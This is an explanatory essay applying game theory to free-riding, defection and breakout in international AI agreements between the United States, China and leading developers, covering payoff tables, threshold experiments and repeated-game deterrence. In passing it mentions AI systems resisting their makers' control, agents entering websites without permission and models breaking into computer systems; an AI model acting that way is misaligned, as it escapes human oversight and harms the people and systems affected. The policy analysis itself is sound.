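# Free-riding and defection in international AI agreements among a few states and developers

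## The parties, the rules and the basic game

An international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) would set shared rules for states or companies on how fast they build the most capable AI systems and what precautions they take. These systems could give whoever has them first a commercial and military advantage. They may also do harm far outside the country that built them, through cyberattacks, help in making weapons, or loss of human control. So each member has a reason to want the others to hold back, and possibly a reason not to hold back itself. Economists and arms control scholars call the two main forms of this temptation free-riding and defection. They analyse both with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

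### Who would have to agree, and to what

The parties are the few companies that train the most capable AI systems, called developers here, and their host governments. The developers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI in China. A host government is the state with legal power over a developer or over the data centres it uses. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, puts the United States and China far ahead of everyone else. It cites a forecast of $98 billion for Chinese AI investment in 2025 and $110 billion for private AI investment in the United States. The two figures are not exactly comparable because the American one excludes public money, but according to the paper the two countries together outspend the rest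 of the world.

Host governments also control some of what developers need. The US government licenses exports of advanced chips. In November 2026 Nvidia's H200 was the most advanced chip that Chinese buyers could get under licence, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened its limits again, including on chips in overseas data centres where Chinese firms rent computing power.

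The bluntest rule these parties could agree on is a pause, under which developers stop training systems more capable than today's for some period. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, called in November for Congress to urgently pause advanced AI development, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. An act of Congress would stop only American developers, so an international pause would also need the Chinese government to stop Chinese developers.

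A narrower rule would cap training compute, which is the amount of calculation a developer uses to train a system. Such a cap is attractive because large amounts of compute need chips, buildings and electricity, which outsiders can measure more easily than ideas. But developers keep finding ways to get more capability out of the same compute, so a fixed cap restricts capability less over time, even if everyone complies.

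Governments could instead require developers to show through tests that a system lacks certain dangerous abilities before they sell access to it. This costs developers less than a pause. It also leaves them free to train whatever they like and use it in-house.

Access for inspectors supports verification, the work of gathering and judging evidence on whether parties keep the rule, but it limits nothing by itself. Wilkinson and colleagues see such access as one of the main obstacles to an agreement. They argue that the Chinese government cannot accept provisions that give third parties access to confidential training processes and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained system). They also argue that the US government has no incentive to constrain its industry by treaty when it can regulate at home. They concluded in March 2026 that enforceable agreements were politically untenable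 for both governments.

### What existed at the end of 2026

The two governments talked much more after March. On 29 September President Donald Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. NDTV Profit lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the accord is voluntary, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers. First, companies agree to monitor their models during training and deployment, especially for cyber, biological and chemical threats, and to make sure that the models do not break into computer systems. Second, an internal team checks that these controls work. Third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them again. Fourth, an independent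 committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems found.

On paper, the accord requires a fair amount of checking, but it is not a law and provides for neither a common government-appointed auditor nor a single method of testing. A company that keeps its promise will therefore find it hard to prove this to a rival, or to judge whether the rival has kept its own. No Chinese developer has signed the accord.

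The US and Chinese governments agreed at a summit in Beijing in May to begin new talks on AI safety, Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. After President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in late September, the White House announced a US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue and a "communication channel" for AI incidents. Both governments confirmed the channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had made clear which incidents would call for using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

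Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, that both governments would need domestic rules requiring their large AI companies to report serious incidents before they could settle on a threshold for telling each other. He thought one likely trigger would be an AI agent, a system that acts on its own over many steps, getting into websites or other internet resources without permission. Reuters, as relayed by VOA (2026), reported that the channel was still not working by mid-November and that senior officials were mostly contacting one another directly.

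Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, told CNBC that the two had agreed that neither side should launch a major military operation without a human being involved. This is the closest thing to a shared rule on AI that the year produced, but it is weak. VOA did not find the agreement in any of the written statements that followed the talks. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), the Chinese state newspaper's account of the meeting, reports that Xi urged both sides to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, but does not mention military decisions. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The agreement also covers only how armed forces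 use AI, so it does not limit what developers build.

The two presidents differed on such limits. Trump warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The Chinese government's summary of the talks mentions a pledge of greater cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. Trump, Xi and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, issued a joint statement in the same city. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) lists nuclear risk reduction and energy supplies among the statement's subjects, but not AI.

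As of 3 December 2026, the US and Chinese governments appear to have no binding agreement on AI that gives anyone a right of inspection. Press accounts of their three summits describe none, though they would not cover a secret understanding. A fourth meeting between Trump and Xi was due later that month.

### Free-riding, defection, withdrawal and breakout

Suppose that the United States, China and a dozen other states agree to cap training compute.

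Free-riding means benefiting from the safety that others' restraint provides while carrying less than one's share of the burden. A state free-rides if it never joins the agreement and its data centres take the business that capped developers turn away. Members can also free-ride, for instance by signing and then contributing nothing to the inspectorate.

Defection means breaking a rule one has accepted, usually in secret. A developer defects if it splits an oversized training run across two data centres and reports each half as a separate run under the cap.

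Withdrawal means leaving the agreement openly. A host government gives notice, and after the notice period the agreement no longer limits what that country's developers train. An open exit is easier for the remaining parties to handle than a secret breach of the same size, because they know about it and can adjust.

Breakout is a defection that wins a decisive lead before the other parties can respond. For example, a hidden training run might produce a system that can do most of the developer's own research. By the time the other parties find out, they are two years behind a rival that is speeding up. Most defections would not create such a lead, and a training run slightly over the cap would be a breach but probably harmless.

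### The payoff table

Now reduce the situation to two parties, A and B. Each decides once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to keep the rule or break it, and neither gets a chance to reply. (Under that assumption a party that breaks the rule alone always breaks out.) Four outcomes are possible. In each cell, A's payoff comes first:

| | B keeps the rule | B breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|
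| **A keeps the rule** | C, C | S, T |
| **A breaks the rule** | T, S | R, R |

T is a party's payoff from breaking out alone, C its payoff from mutual compliance, R its payoff from an open race, and S its payoff from complying while the other party breaks out. Many textbooks write R for mutual cooperation, which is C in this table, and P for mutual defection, which is R in this table. A payoff is one number that sums up everything the party cares about in an outcome, including wealth, security and the risk of catastrophe.

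To predict what the parties will do, game theorists look for a Nash equilibrium, an idea the mathematician John Nash introduced in 1950. It is a set of choices, one for each party, from which no party can gain by changing its own choice alone. A cell of the table is an equilibrium if A would do no better in the other row, given B's choice, and B would do no better in the other column, given A's choice. The idea suits agreements between great powers because no court can force either of them to comply, so a treaty has to be one that each side wants to keep as long as the other does. An equilibrium can still be very bad for every party.

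The equilibria depend on how the parties rank the four payoffs, and three rankings matter most. The numbers below are invented. The rankings in the second and third rows each come from swapping two payoffs in the first.

| Game | Ranking | T | C | R | S | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > C > R > S | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Both break the rule |
| Stag hunt | C > T > R > S | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 | Both keep it, or both break it |
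| Chicken | T > C > S > R | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 | One breaks it, the other keeps it |

In the prisoner's dilemma, if B complies, A gets 5 by breaking the rule and 3 by keeping it. If B breaks the rule, A gets 1 by also breaking it and 0 by keeping it. A therefore does better by breaking the rule whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both break it and get 1 each, when they could have had 3. For two AI powers, this would mean that sole possession of the most capable systems is worth more than shared safety, and that living under a rival who has them is worse than racing. Wilkinson and colleagues similarly describe the competition as a race for an advantage that rivals could not match, in which losing looks like a threat to national existence. Trust does not solve the problem, because even a government certain that the other will comply does better by cheating. The payoffs have to change. With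 these numbers, a certain penalty of more than 2 for any breach would make compliance the better choice.

The stag hunt is named after a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau in which hunters can catch a stag only together, but each is tempted to chase a hare instead. In this game, C is higher than T. Two governments would be in this position if both believed that releasing a system before it has been tested endangers its own builder, so that a lead won that way is worth less than joint restraint. Mutual compliance is then an equilibrium, but so is the race, because neither government wants to be the only one holding back.

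What decides the matter is confidence. Let x be the probability, in A's eyes, that B will comply. Complying gives A an expected payoff of 5x, and breaking the rule gives 3x + (1 − x), or 1 + 2x. Complying is the better choice when x is above one third. But make it ruinous to be left behind, with S at −5 in place of 0, and the threshold rises to three quarters. A government can sincerely prefer the agreement and still race, out of fear alone. Inspectors would be useful in this game mainly for the reassurance they give. (The ranking needs R above S. If S were above R as well, complying would be best whatever the other did, and there would be no problem to solve.)

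In Chicken, two drivers head straight at each other, each hoping that the other will swerve. S is above R in this game because an open race is so dangerous that a government would rather fall behind than join one. Mutual compliance is not stable, since either party could get 5 instead of 3 by breaking the rule. The race is not stable either, since each party would do better by complying while the other races. In each of the two equilibria in the table, one power breaks the rule and the other tolerates it. The party that can visibly commit itself first has the advantage, perhaps by spending so much on data centres that the other no longer believes it will turn back. The danger is that both will commit themselves this way and end up in the race.

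Chicken also has an equilibrium in which each party picks at random. With the numbers in the table, each breaks the rule two times in three, and they race in four cases out of nine. Making the race worse reduces rule-breaking but does not eliminate it. If the race is a catastrophe, with R at −10, each breaks the rule only about 15% of the time, and they race in about 2% of cases.

The parties may rank the outcomes differently. If A has the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma and B those of the stag hunt, A breaks the rule whatever B does, and B, seeing this, races too because it prefers 1 to 0. One party with A's payoffs is therefore enough to make the agreement fail. So each government has to care what the other believes about AI, including whether it thinks it can win. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said in remarks reported by VOA that the United States is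 ahead but China remains close enough to believe it can catch up. Which game the two countries are in is disputed.

### Safety as a public good

With more than two parties, the same temptation arises over what economists call a public good, such as clean air or national defence. The provider of a public good cannot keep anyone from enjoying it, and one person's enjoyment leaves no less for others. Lower global risk from AI is a public good in this sense. If restraint by American and Chinese developers makes a disaster less likely, people in Brazil and Kenya are safer too, though their governments gave up nothing for it. The lost sales and technical lead fall on each developer that holds back and on its host government. Suppose that ten states each consider restraint, and that a state that holds back loses 3 but adds 1 to the safety of all ten, itself included. If all ten hold back, each gains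 10 and loses 3, for a net gain of 7. If one stops while the other nine carry on, it gets 9. If all of them stop, each gets 0. Whatever the others do, a state saves 3 and forgoes 1 by stopping, so this is a prisoner's dilemma with ten players.

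## When breaking the rules pays

The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt differ only in whether T is larger than C. The difference, T − C, is the temptation, which is what a party gains by breaking out alone while the other keeps the rule. Its components matter because two governments can face the same technology and disagree about every one of them. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) builds all four payoffs from the same few ingredients, which makes the components of the temptation easy to separate.

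### The parts of the temptation

In Gan's game, two countries have agreed to pause the development of their most capable AI systems, and each can either keep pausing or secretly carry on. (Gan uses the payoffs to work out how much monitoring such a pause needs and how long it can last.) Eight quantities go into them:

| Symbol | Meaning | Gan's value |
|---|---|---|
| Y | What survival is worth to a country, apart from any control over AI | 1 |
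| Z | What sole strategic control is worth on top of that | 4 |
| χ | The country's share of control when both sides pause or both race | 0.5 |
| h₀ | Probability of catastrophe if both pause (p₀ in Gan's paper) | 0.1 |
| h₁ | Probability of catastrophe if one breaks out alone (p₁) | 0.2 |
| h₂ | Probability of catastrophe if both race (p₂) | 0.4 |
| c | Cost of developing | 0.8 |
| d | Cost of pausing | 0.2 |

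A catastrophe destroys both Y and Z, but the country has spent its money either way. Each payoff is therefore the chance of escaping catastrophe, times what the country then has, minus the cost:

- T = (1 − h₁)(Y + Z) − c = 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2
- C = (1 − h₀)(Y + χZ) − d = 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5
- R = (1 − h₂)(Y + χZ) − c = 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0
- S = (1 − h₁)Y − d = 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6

The two countries face a prisoner's dilemma. If one complies while the other breaks out, the complying country loses all control and also bears the risk that the violator creates, h₁.

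Subtracting C from T and collecting terms gives the temptation in three parts:

T − C = (1 − h₀)(1 − χ)Z − (h₁ − h₀)(Y + Z) − (c − d)

The first part is the gain from sole control. The violator already has half of the control under the agreement, so breaking out gains it only the other half, worth 1.8. The second is the violator's own expected loss from a catastrophe. Breaking out raises the risk of catastrophe by ten percentage points, and the violator would lose 5 if one happened, so the expected loss rises by 0.5. The third is the extra cost of developing rather than pausing, which is 0.6. The net gain is 1.8 − 0.5 − 0.6 = 0.7.

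The violator's calculation leaves out the other country's payoff, which drops from 2.5 to 0.6. Most of that loss is control transferred to the violator. But the two countries' combined payoff also falls, from 5.0 under the agreement to 3.8 after the breakout. Half of this net loss of 1.2 is added risk and half is development costs. The formula also omits countries outside the agreement, which bear the risk too.

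### When the risk outweighs the prize

If h₁, the risk of breaking out alone, rises while everything else stays fixed, each extra percentage point lowers the violator's payoff by 0.05, so a 14-point increase cancels a temptation of 0.7. Once h₁ passes 34%, a party does better by complying when the other party complies, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt.

| Risk if one party breaks out (h₁) | Prize | Own share of risk | Development cost | T − C | Game |
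|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | +1.8 | −0.5 | −0.6 | +0.7 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 34% | +1.8 | −1.2 | −0.6 | 0 | On the border |
| 40% | +1.8 | −1.5 | −0.6 | −0.3 | Stag hunt |

Above the border, the agreement can still fail if one party doubts that the other will comply, and just above it even modest doubt is enough. At 40%, T is 2.2 and S is 0.4. If x is the probability that the other party complies, the expected payoff is 2.5x + 0.4(1 − x) for complying and 2.2x + 1.0(1 − x) for breaking the rule. Complying is at least as good only if x is two thirds or more. At 37%, x must be at least 79%, and just past 34% it must be close to 100%.

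The danger of an open race, h₂, does not affect the temptation. If h₁ stays at 20% and h₂ rises above 53%, R falls below S and the game becomes Chicken, in which each country still gains by breaking out alone. Convincing a government that a race would be a disaster will therefore not make it comply unless it also believes that running alone is dangerous.

Gan's scenario draws on risk figures from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the scenario, the probability of catastrophe is 80% if a race starts when the pause would have, and 2.3% if both sides keep a 36-month pause. Gan finds that, at those risks, the leading country would rather keep waiting than respond to a rival's breakout.

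The 34% comes from inputs that Gan chose as illustrations, so it is not an estimate. Gan says that no evidence guides Y and Z. The result is also sensitive to the inputs. The temptation falls to zero at a risk of 20% if sole control is worth 2 instead of 4, and at about 45% if it is worth 10. The open race has a risk of 40%, and a breakout by one country should not be riskier than a race between two, so the game cannot become a stag hunt if sole control is worth 10.

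### Two arguments that a race defeats itself

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, try to show that the temptation disappears on the assumptions of the people who want to race. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The first state to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental work, would gain a decisive military advantage that even a nuclear arsenal could not offset.
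2. States are rational, know this, and put their own survival first.
3. A rival that sees such a project coming therefore has reason to attack the data centres and chip factories behind it, or to steal the results. The builder avoids this only if the rival does not understand what is at stake (which contradicts step 2), cannot see the project (hard to arrange at that size), or expects to win itself (which means a close race with no time to spare for safety).
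4. An advantage that large requires a very fast jump in capability, since rivals could keep pace with a slow one. A fast jump leaves the least time to work out how to control the system, and a system that can defeat any army also threatens its builder if control fails.
5. Even a system that stays under control gives the few people who run it the same advantage over their own country. The United States could win the race and lose its democracy.
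6. Winning is therefore worth less than mutual restraint, and the game is a stag hunt, which Katzke and Futerman call a trust dilemma.

They take no position on how likely loss of control is. Their conclusion that C is above T rests largely on step 2. A state that wants only to survive gains little from sole control if its rival is really holding back, because it is already secure. In Gan's terms, the prize is near zero, so almost any added risk or drawback outweighs it. If a state wants more than survival, the conclusion depends on how big the dangers in steps 3 to 5 are, which the argument leaves open.

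On the reading that fits their text, Katzke and Futerman's illustrative payoffs to a state are 10 if both states comply (C), 2 if it defects while the other complies (T), 1 if both defect (R) and 0 if it complies while the other defects (S). A state with those payoffs should comply if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will. They therefore expect that verification "could be far from perfect" and still support cooperation.

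Another example in the same paper leads to the opposite conclusion. In it, the United States is about to build superintelligence and is 90% confident that it can control it. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not, an outcome it considers as bad as losing control. It therefore builds, accepting a 10% chance of the worst outcome rather than a 20% chance. With these numbers, it would hold back only if it were more than 90% sure that China would too. This example seems closer to the paper's premises, because for a state that puts survival first, being at a rival's mercy is far more than one point worse than racing. Katzke and Futerman may be right that the game is a stag hunt, but cooperating seems to require a great deal of confidence in the other side.

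Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reach the stag hunt by another route. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as good as the most competent people at every kind of mental work. They take the case for racing to it to rest on four assumptions: that AGI is feasible soon, that whoever alone controls it can dominate everyone else, that a country's security depends on who that is, and that some rival is racing or will. They begin with payoffs that fit this view and revise one payoff at a time:

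| Stage of the argument | T | C | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The view of those who favour racing | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| A race is more dangerous than they allow | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Winning may not bring domination | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperation has benefits of its own | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

They have two main reasons for lowering R. First, AI that resists its makers' control is only one of five catastrophes they consider possible. The others are misuse by whoever controls the system, preventive war, an accumulation of smaller disruptions, and a gradual handover of power to machines. Technical safety research alone would not prevent those four. Second, racing leaves less time for that research. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems before the next replaces it.

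They lower T because domination may require more than a small lead, and a rival that falls behind can steal model weights or sabotage data centres. One objection is that AI that speeds up AI research could quickly create a huge lead. They answer that such rapid progress would also make it more likely that nobody stays in control. They raise C because countries that cooperate could share safety research, work together against misuse, and lower the risk of war.

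The last row has the same payoffs as the stag hunt in the opening section, so it has the same one-in-three threshold for trust. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum ask readers to trust the order of the payoffs, not the numbers, but the order still shows which steps the argument depends on. Making the race more dangerous lowers R, but the game remains a prisoner's dilemma. The temptation disappears only when T falls to C, and the game becomes a stag hunt only when C rises. They could have made a stronger case by also reducing the lone racer's payoff to reflect the danger it creates, as Gan does with h₁.

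They reply that no rival is certain to race, and that racing makes a rival more likely to do so. They take no stand on whether a country should race against a rival that is certain to race. They also judged in mid-2025 that no race to AGI was under way, citing low government investment in the most advanced systems and the movement of researchers between countries. Less than a year later, Wilkinson and colleagues described the competition between the United States and China as a race.

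### Why a government might still break out

The payoffs depend on what leaders believe, and they may not believe in the danger. If all three catastrophe probabilities in Gan's formulas are set to zero, T becomes 4.2, C 2.8, R 2.2 and S 0.8. The temptation to defect doubles to 1.4. The agreement's advantage over the race also shrinks to 0.6, all of it saved development cost, so a leader who sees no danger has little reason to pay for inspectors.

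Some influential Americans have talked as if they rank the outcomes this way. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme to acquire AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project. The US government's AI Action Plan of 2025 called it imperative that the United States and its allies win the race. An essay from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, quoted by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, calls Chinese dominance "the single greatest risk of AI". Public statements are weak evidence of private rankings, because people also make them to win budgets and avoid regulation. But these statements give no indication that fear of catastrophe has removed the temptation to defect.

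A government may also want power for its own sake, not just as protection. That raises Z and the risk the government will run, but only up to a point. Suppose it cares only about control. Under the agreement it has half of the control and a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe, for an expected share of 45%. Breaking out gives it all of the control with probability 1 − h₁, so it is tempted only if h₁ is below 55%. If it expected only a tenth of the control under the agreement, that threshold would be 91%.

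When the two sides are unequal, the weaker one is therefore more tempted to defect. Suppose the leader expects 60% of the control and the follower 40%, with Gan's other values unchanged. The leader stops being tempted once the risk, h₁, passes about 27%, but the follower remains tempted until it reaches about 41%. At a risk of 30%, the leader has the payoffs of a stag hunt and the follower those of a prisoner's dilemma, so the agreement fails. An argument that persuades Washington might thus not persuade Beijing, or the reverse, depending on who thinks it is behind.

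A third difficulty is that each government may think its own programme is the safer one, though they cannot both be right. Gan's own model assumes that the follower builds up safety knowledge at half the leader's rate. Suppose each government puts the risk from a breakout by the other at 40% and from its own at 20%. Each then has a T of 3.2 and an S of 0.4, which is a prisoner's dilemma with more to fear than before. Both accept that a careless breakout carries a 40% risk, and the game would be a stag hunt if each applied that figure to itself. Evidence that AI in general is dangerous does not help much here and may make racing look more urgent. Each government would need evidence about its own systems that it finds hard to dismiss.

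### Known and unknown danger lines

Experiments on climate cooperation suggest when fear of a shared catastrophe holds a group together. They build on a theory by the economist Scott Barrett. In *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, he argues that "nature herself enforces an agreement" if countries know where the threshold for catastrophe lies and avoiding it is worth enough to each of them, because a country that does less than its part then brings the catastrophe on itself.

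Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested this with 400 students at the University of Magdeburg, in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips for a common pot at €0.10 each, and ten more at €1 each. Every chip in the pot paid each member of the group €0.05, whoever had bought it. Each member lost €15 if the group fell short of a threshold, which in the basic version was 150 chips, or 15 per student. The students first announced a target for the group and their own pledges, neither binding, and then chose how much to give.

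The students had good reason to give their share, because if the other nine gave 15 chips each, the last student's 15 chips cost €6 and averted a loss of €15. Eight of ten groups reached the threshold. In a second version, the students knew the threshold but knew only that the loss would be between €10 and €20, and all ten groups reached the threshold.

In two further versions, the threshold was equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, and the students learned where it was only after giving. Within that range, each expensive chip lowered the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. That was worth €0.15 to the student who bought it, plus the usual €0.05, but the chip cost €1. It was worth €2 to the whole group, so this was a prisoner's dilemma again. All 20 groups ended in catastrophe. They gave an average of 77 chips in one version and 80 in the other, although their members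 had pledged slightly more than students in the groups that knew the threshold.

How precise does the knowledge have to be? Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, derived a dividing line. Suppose that the threshold may lie anywhere in a range W chips wide and that the group is giving enough to be safe. A student who holds back one expensive chip saves €0.95, after giving up the €0.05 it would have paid, and adds 1/W to the chance of losing €15. Giving pays as long as 15/W is at least 0.95, which means a range of no more than 15.8 chips. The size of the group does not matter. They compared five ranges, with ten groups of ten for each:

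| Threshold | Width of range | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe | Students who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 10 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 20 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 30 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 100 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

Cooperation broke down roughly where the theory predicted. In the second row, the other six groups still had at least a 30% chance of escaping. The first and last rows match the 2012 results so closely that they probably describe the same groups, so the two studies are not fully independent.

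A later test was closer to real negotiations, in which countries act repeatedly and learn as they go. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, had 240 people in Western Australia play ten rounds in groups of six. Most groups began with a threshold that could be anywhere from $0 to $240, and some learned halfway through that the range was narrower. Narrowing it to within 10% of its expected value of $120 raised contributions and made catastrophe less likely, though not reliably, and narrowing it to within 30% did not help. Hurlstone and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people cooperated more with an uncertain threshold than with none, but an uncertain threshold is still a poor basis for a treaty.

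For AI, the threshold would be the level of capability beyond which people lose control of a system or someone can do catastrophic harm with it. Researchers disagree about where that level is and whether a single one exists. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that catastrophe could come at several stages, some of them long after AGI. This uncertainty is far too wide for the risk of catastrophe to deter a developer. Suppose a developer gains 1 from each step up in capability and would lose 20 in a catastrophe. If the danger lies somewhere in the next ten steps, the average loss per step is 2 and the developer should stop. If it could lie anywhere in the next hundred, the average loss per step is only 0.2 and the developer keeps going, even though the catastrophe would be just as bad.

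The experiments probably understate the temptation to defect in AI, because the students stood to lose only a few euros and none of them could gain power over the others by keeping chips back. On the other hand, the students' danger depended on what the whole group gave, so each could hope that others would make up the difference. In AI, a single developer might cause the catastrophe alone, so a developer that knew the threshold for catastrophe would have a strong self-interested reason not to cross it.

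More encouragingly, uncertainty about the size of the loss did not hurt cooperation, so governments may not need to settle whether the worst case is human extinction or something less before they can cooperate. They lack an agreed line, but they can draw one themselves, such as a cap on training compute, and make it as precise as they like. Crossing such a line is not in itself a disaster for the violator, however, so the other parties have to impose the penalty. Barrett and Dannenberg draw the same conclusion for the climate, using as their model the Montreal Protocol, which relied on trade restrictions to protect the ozone layer.

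## Repeated dealings and the threat of a reply

A compute cap or a pause will not deter defection unless the parties punish whoever defects. They cannot do this in the payoff table, because each party chooses only once. Real governments would decide again every few months whether to keep to the agreement, so each could make its own restraint depend on the other's. Political scientists use the term "shadow of the future" for the effect of expected future dealings on present choices.

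### How the threat of a race deters

Suppose two parties play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, with no known last round, and both follow a rule called grim trigger, under which each complies until the other breaks the agreement and then races forever. Each party weights the next period's payoff by a discount factor, δ, between 0 and 1. At δ = 0.9, a payoff of 1 is worth 0.9 now if it comes in the next period and 0.81 if it comes in the period after that.

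A party that always complies gets C in every period, which is worth C/(1 − δ) in total. A party that breaks the rule gets T once and R in every later period, which is worth T + δR/(1 − δ). Multiplying both totals by 1 − δ shows that complying is at least as good when

C ≥ (1 − δ)T + δR, or δ ≥ (T − C)/(T − R).

The top of the fraction is the temptation. The bottom is what the violator loses each period once its lone advance has turned into a race. If Gan's values of 3.2, 2.5 and 1.0 are payoffs per period, the fraction is 0.7/2.2, or 0.32, and even a rather impatient government would comply. (Gan's values describe how a whole contest ends. Reading them as payoffs per period treats a catastrophe as one bad period, when it might end everything, so the results only illustrate how the conditions work.)

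Slow discovery helps the violator. If the other party needs L periods to find out, the violator gets T for L periods before the race begins, and the condition becomes

δ^L ≥ (T − C)/(T − R).

For L = 4, δ has to be at least 0.75, and for L = 12 at least 0.91. By this formula, a government that discounts the future by 10% a year should still comply even if a reply would come ten years late. That is hard to believe about AI, and the formula gives this result only because it assumes that a race beginning after ten years of cheating would be on the same terms as one beginning after ten days.

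### If a head start ends the game

Let w be the probability that the violator's head start is decisive. In that case it goes on getting T in every period, and nothing the other party does can change that. With probability 1 − w, the race begins after one period as before. Complying now pays only if

δ(1 − w) ≥ (T − C)/(T − R).

At δ = 0.9, the agreement fails once w passes about 0.65, and above 0.68 it fails however patient the parties are. Gan gets the same figure in a game played only once, where deterrence only just holds when a secret breakout has a 68% chance of succeeding.

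Even these limits are probably too generous, because a winner may do better than T. It might have no more development to pay for and no rival to worry about. If it then got 5 in every later period, which is Gan's full value for survival and sole control, the agreement would fail at δ = 0.9 once w passed 0.36. When w is above 0.55, a patient government has more reason to defect than an impatient one, because it cares more about the long dominance that may follow.

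Delay makes this worse, because each hidden period gives the violator another chance to pull away. A 10% chance per period has the same effect on the violator's calculation as lowering δ from 0.9 to 0.81. With payoffs of 3.2, 2.5 and 1.0 again, and T for the winner:

| Chance of a decisive lead in each hidden period | Longest delay that still deters at δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 periods |
| 5% | 7 periods |
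| 10% | 5 periods |
| 20% | 3 periods |
| 30% | 2 periods |

The main objection to applying repeated-game results to AI is that they come from settings where the victim of a breach can still hit back. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, gives the example of spy satellites, which two states may leave alone because each could retaliate by shooting down the other's. But a state whose rival has secretly built AI that can disable its weapons or outpace its research may have no next round in which to respond.

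The size of w depends on what counts as winning. In one of Gan's simulations, a follower cheats from the first day of a 36-month pause while the leader waits until the end. The follower overtakes the paused leader, but then it has nobody left to copy, and its own research runs at 13% of the leader's pace. After the restart, the leader is still first to build AI that beats human scientists in every field, in month 39.6. If winning means reaching that level first, w is zero for this follower. It could be high if a temporary lead is enough, for instance to carry out a crippling cyberattack.

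In *Part III* of their study of tamper-resistant AI chips, Aarne and Petrie (2025) leave patience out and ask how likely the first defector is to win. They value the agreement at 1, and losing the race or a catastrophe at 0. If winning is worth 1.5 and a race has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, defection is worthwhile only if the first defector has at least a 74% chance of winning. Suppose that a timely reply restores even odds and a late one does nothing to stop the defector from winning. The 74% threshold then corresponds to a 0.48 chance, w, that the reply comes too late. If winning is worth 2 instead, the limit on w drops to 0.11. Aarne and Petrie say their result is sensitive to the value of winning, and nobody has a good way of measuring it.

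An expiry date can also undermine the threat of a reply. In the last period of a pause, neither party has a later reply to fear, so in a prisoner's dilemma both break the rule. Both can foresee this, so neither can deter a violation in the period before by threatening to end cooperation. The same reasoning applies to every earlier period, back to the first. It also applies if both governments expect one of them to win outright by some known year. Renewing an agreement well before it expires would make its end date less certain. Gan thinks that repeated renewal could make cooperation easier, but does not model it.

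### Which replies are believable

A threat deters defection only if it is credible, meaning that the party making it would prefer to carry it out if the other party defected. In a prisoner's dilemma, the threat to resume development is credible, because a party whose rival is already racing gets R by joining in and only S by waiting. In Gan's example, restarting regains half of the strategic control, which is worth 1.2 after allowing for the chance of a catastrophe. Subtracting 0.6 for extra development and 0.2 for the added danger to the country's survival leaves a net gain of 0.4, so the government would restart.

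A threat to start a race is less credible when both parties fear the race more. In Gan's high-risk scenario, the leader's threat is empty when the pause begins. It becomes credible after 6.1 months, because by then safety research has made a race survivable enough for the leader to carry out the threat. Shared safety research can therefore strengthen an agreement's deterrent as well as make AI safer.

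To answer a breach, a party also needs computing power it can use to resume the forbidden work. Aarne and Petrie compare agreements that only monitor what developers do with agreements in which chips block forbidden work. Under monitoring alone, both sides keep large amounts of unrestricted computing power and can respond to a breach at once, but the race that follows may be extremely fast. Chips that block forbidden work make cheating harder, but a state that gets around the block gains a bigger advantage, because its rival's chips are still locked and the rival is less able to respond.

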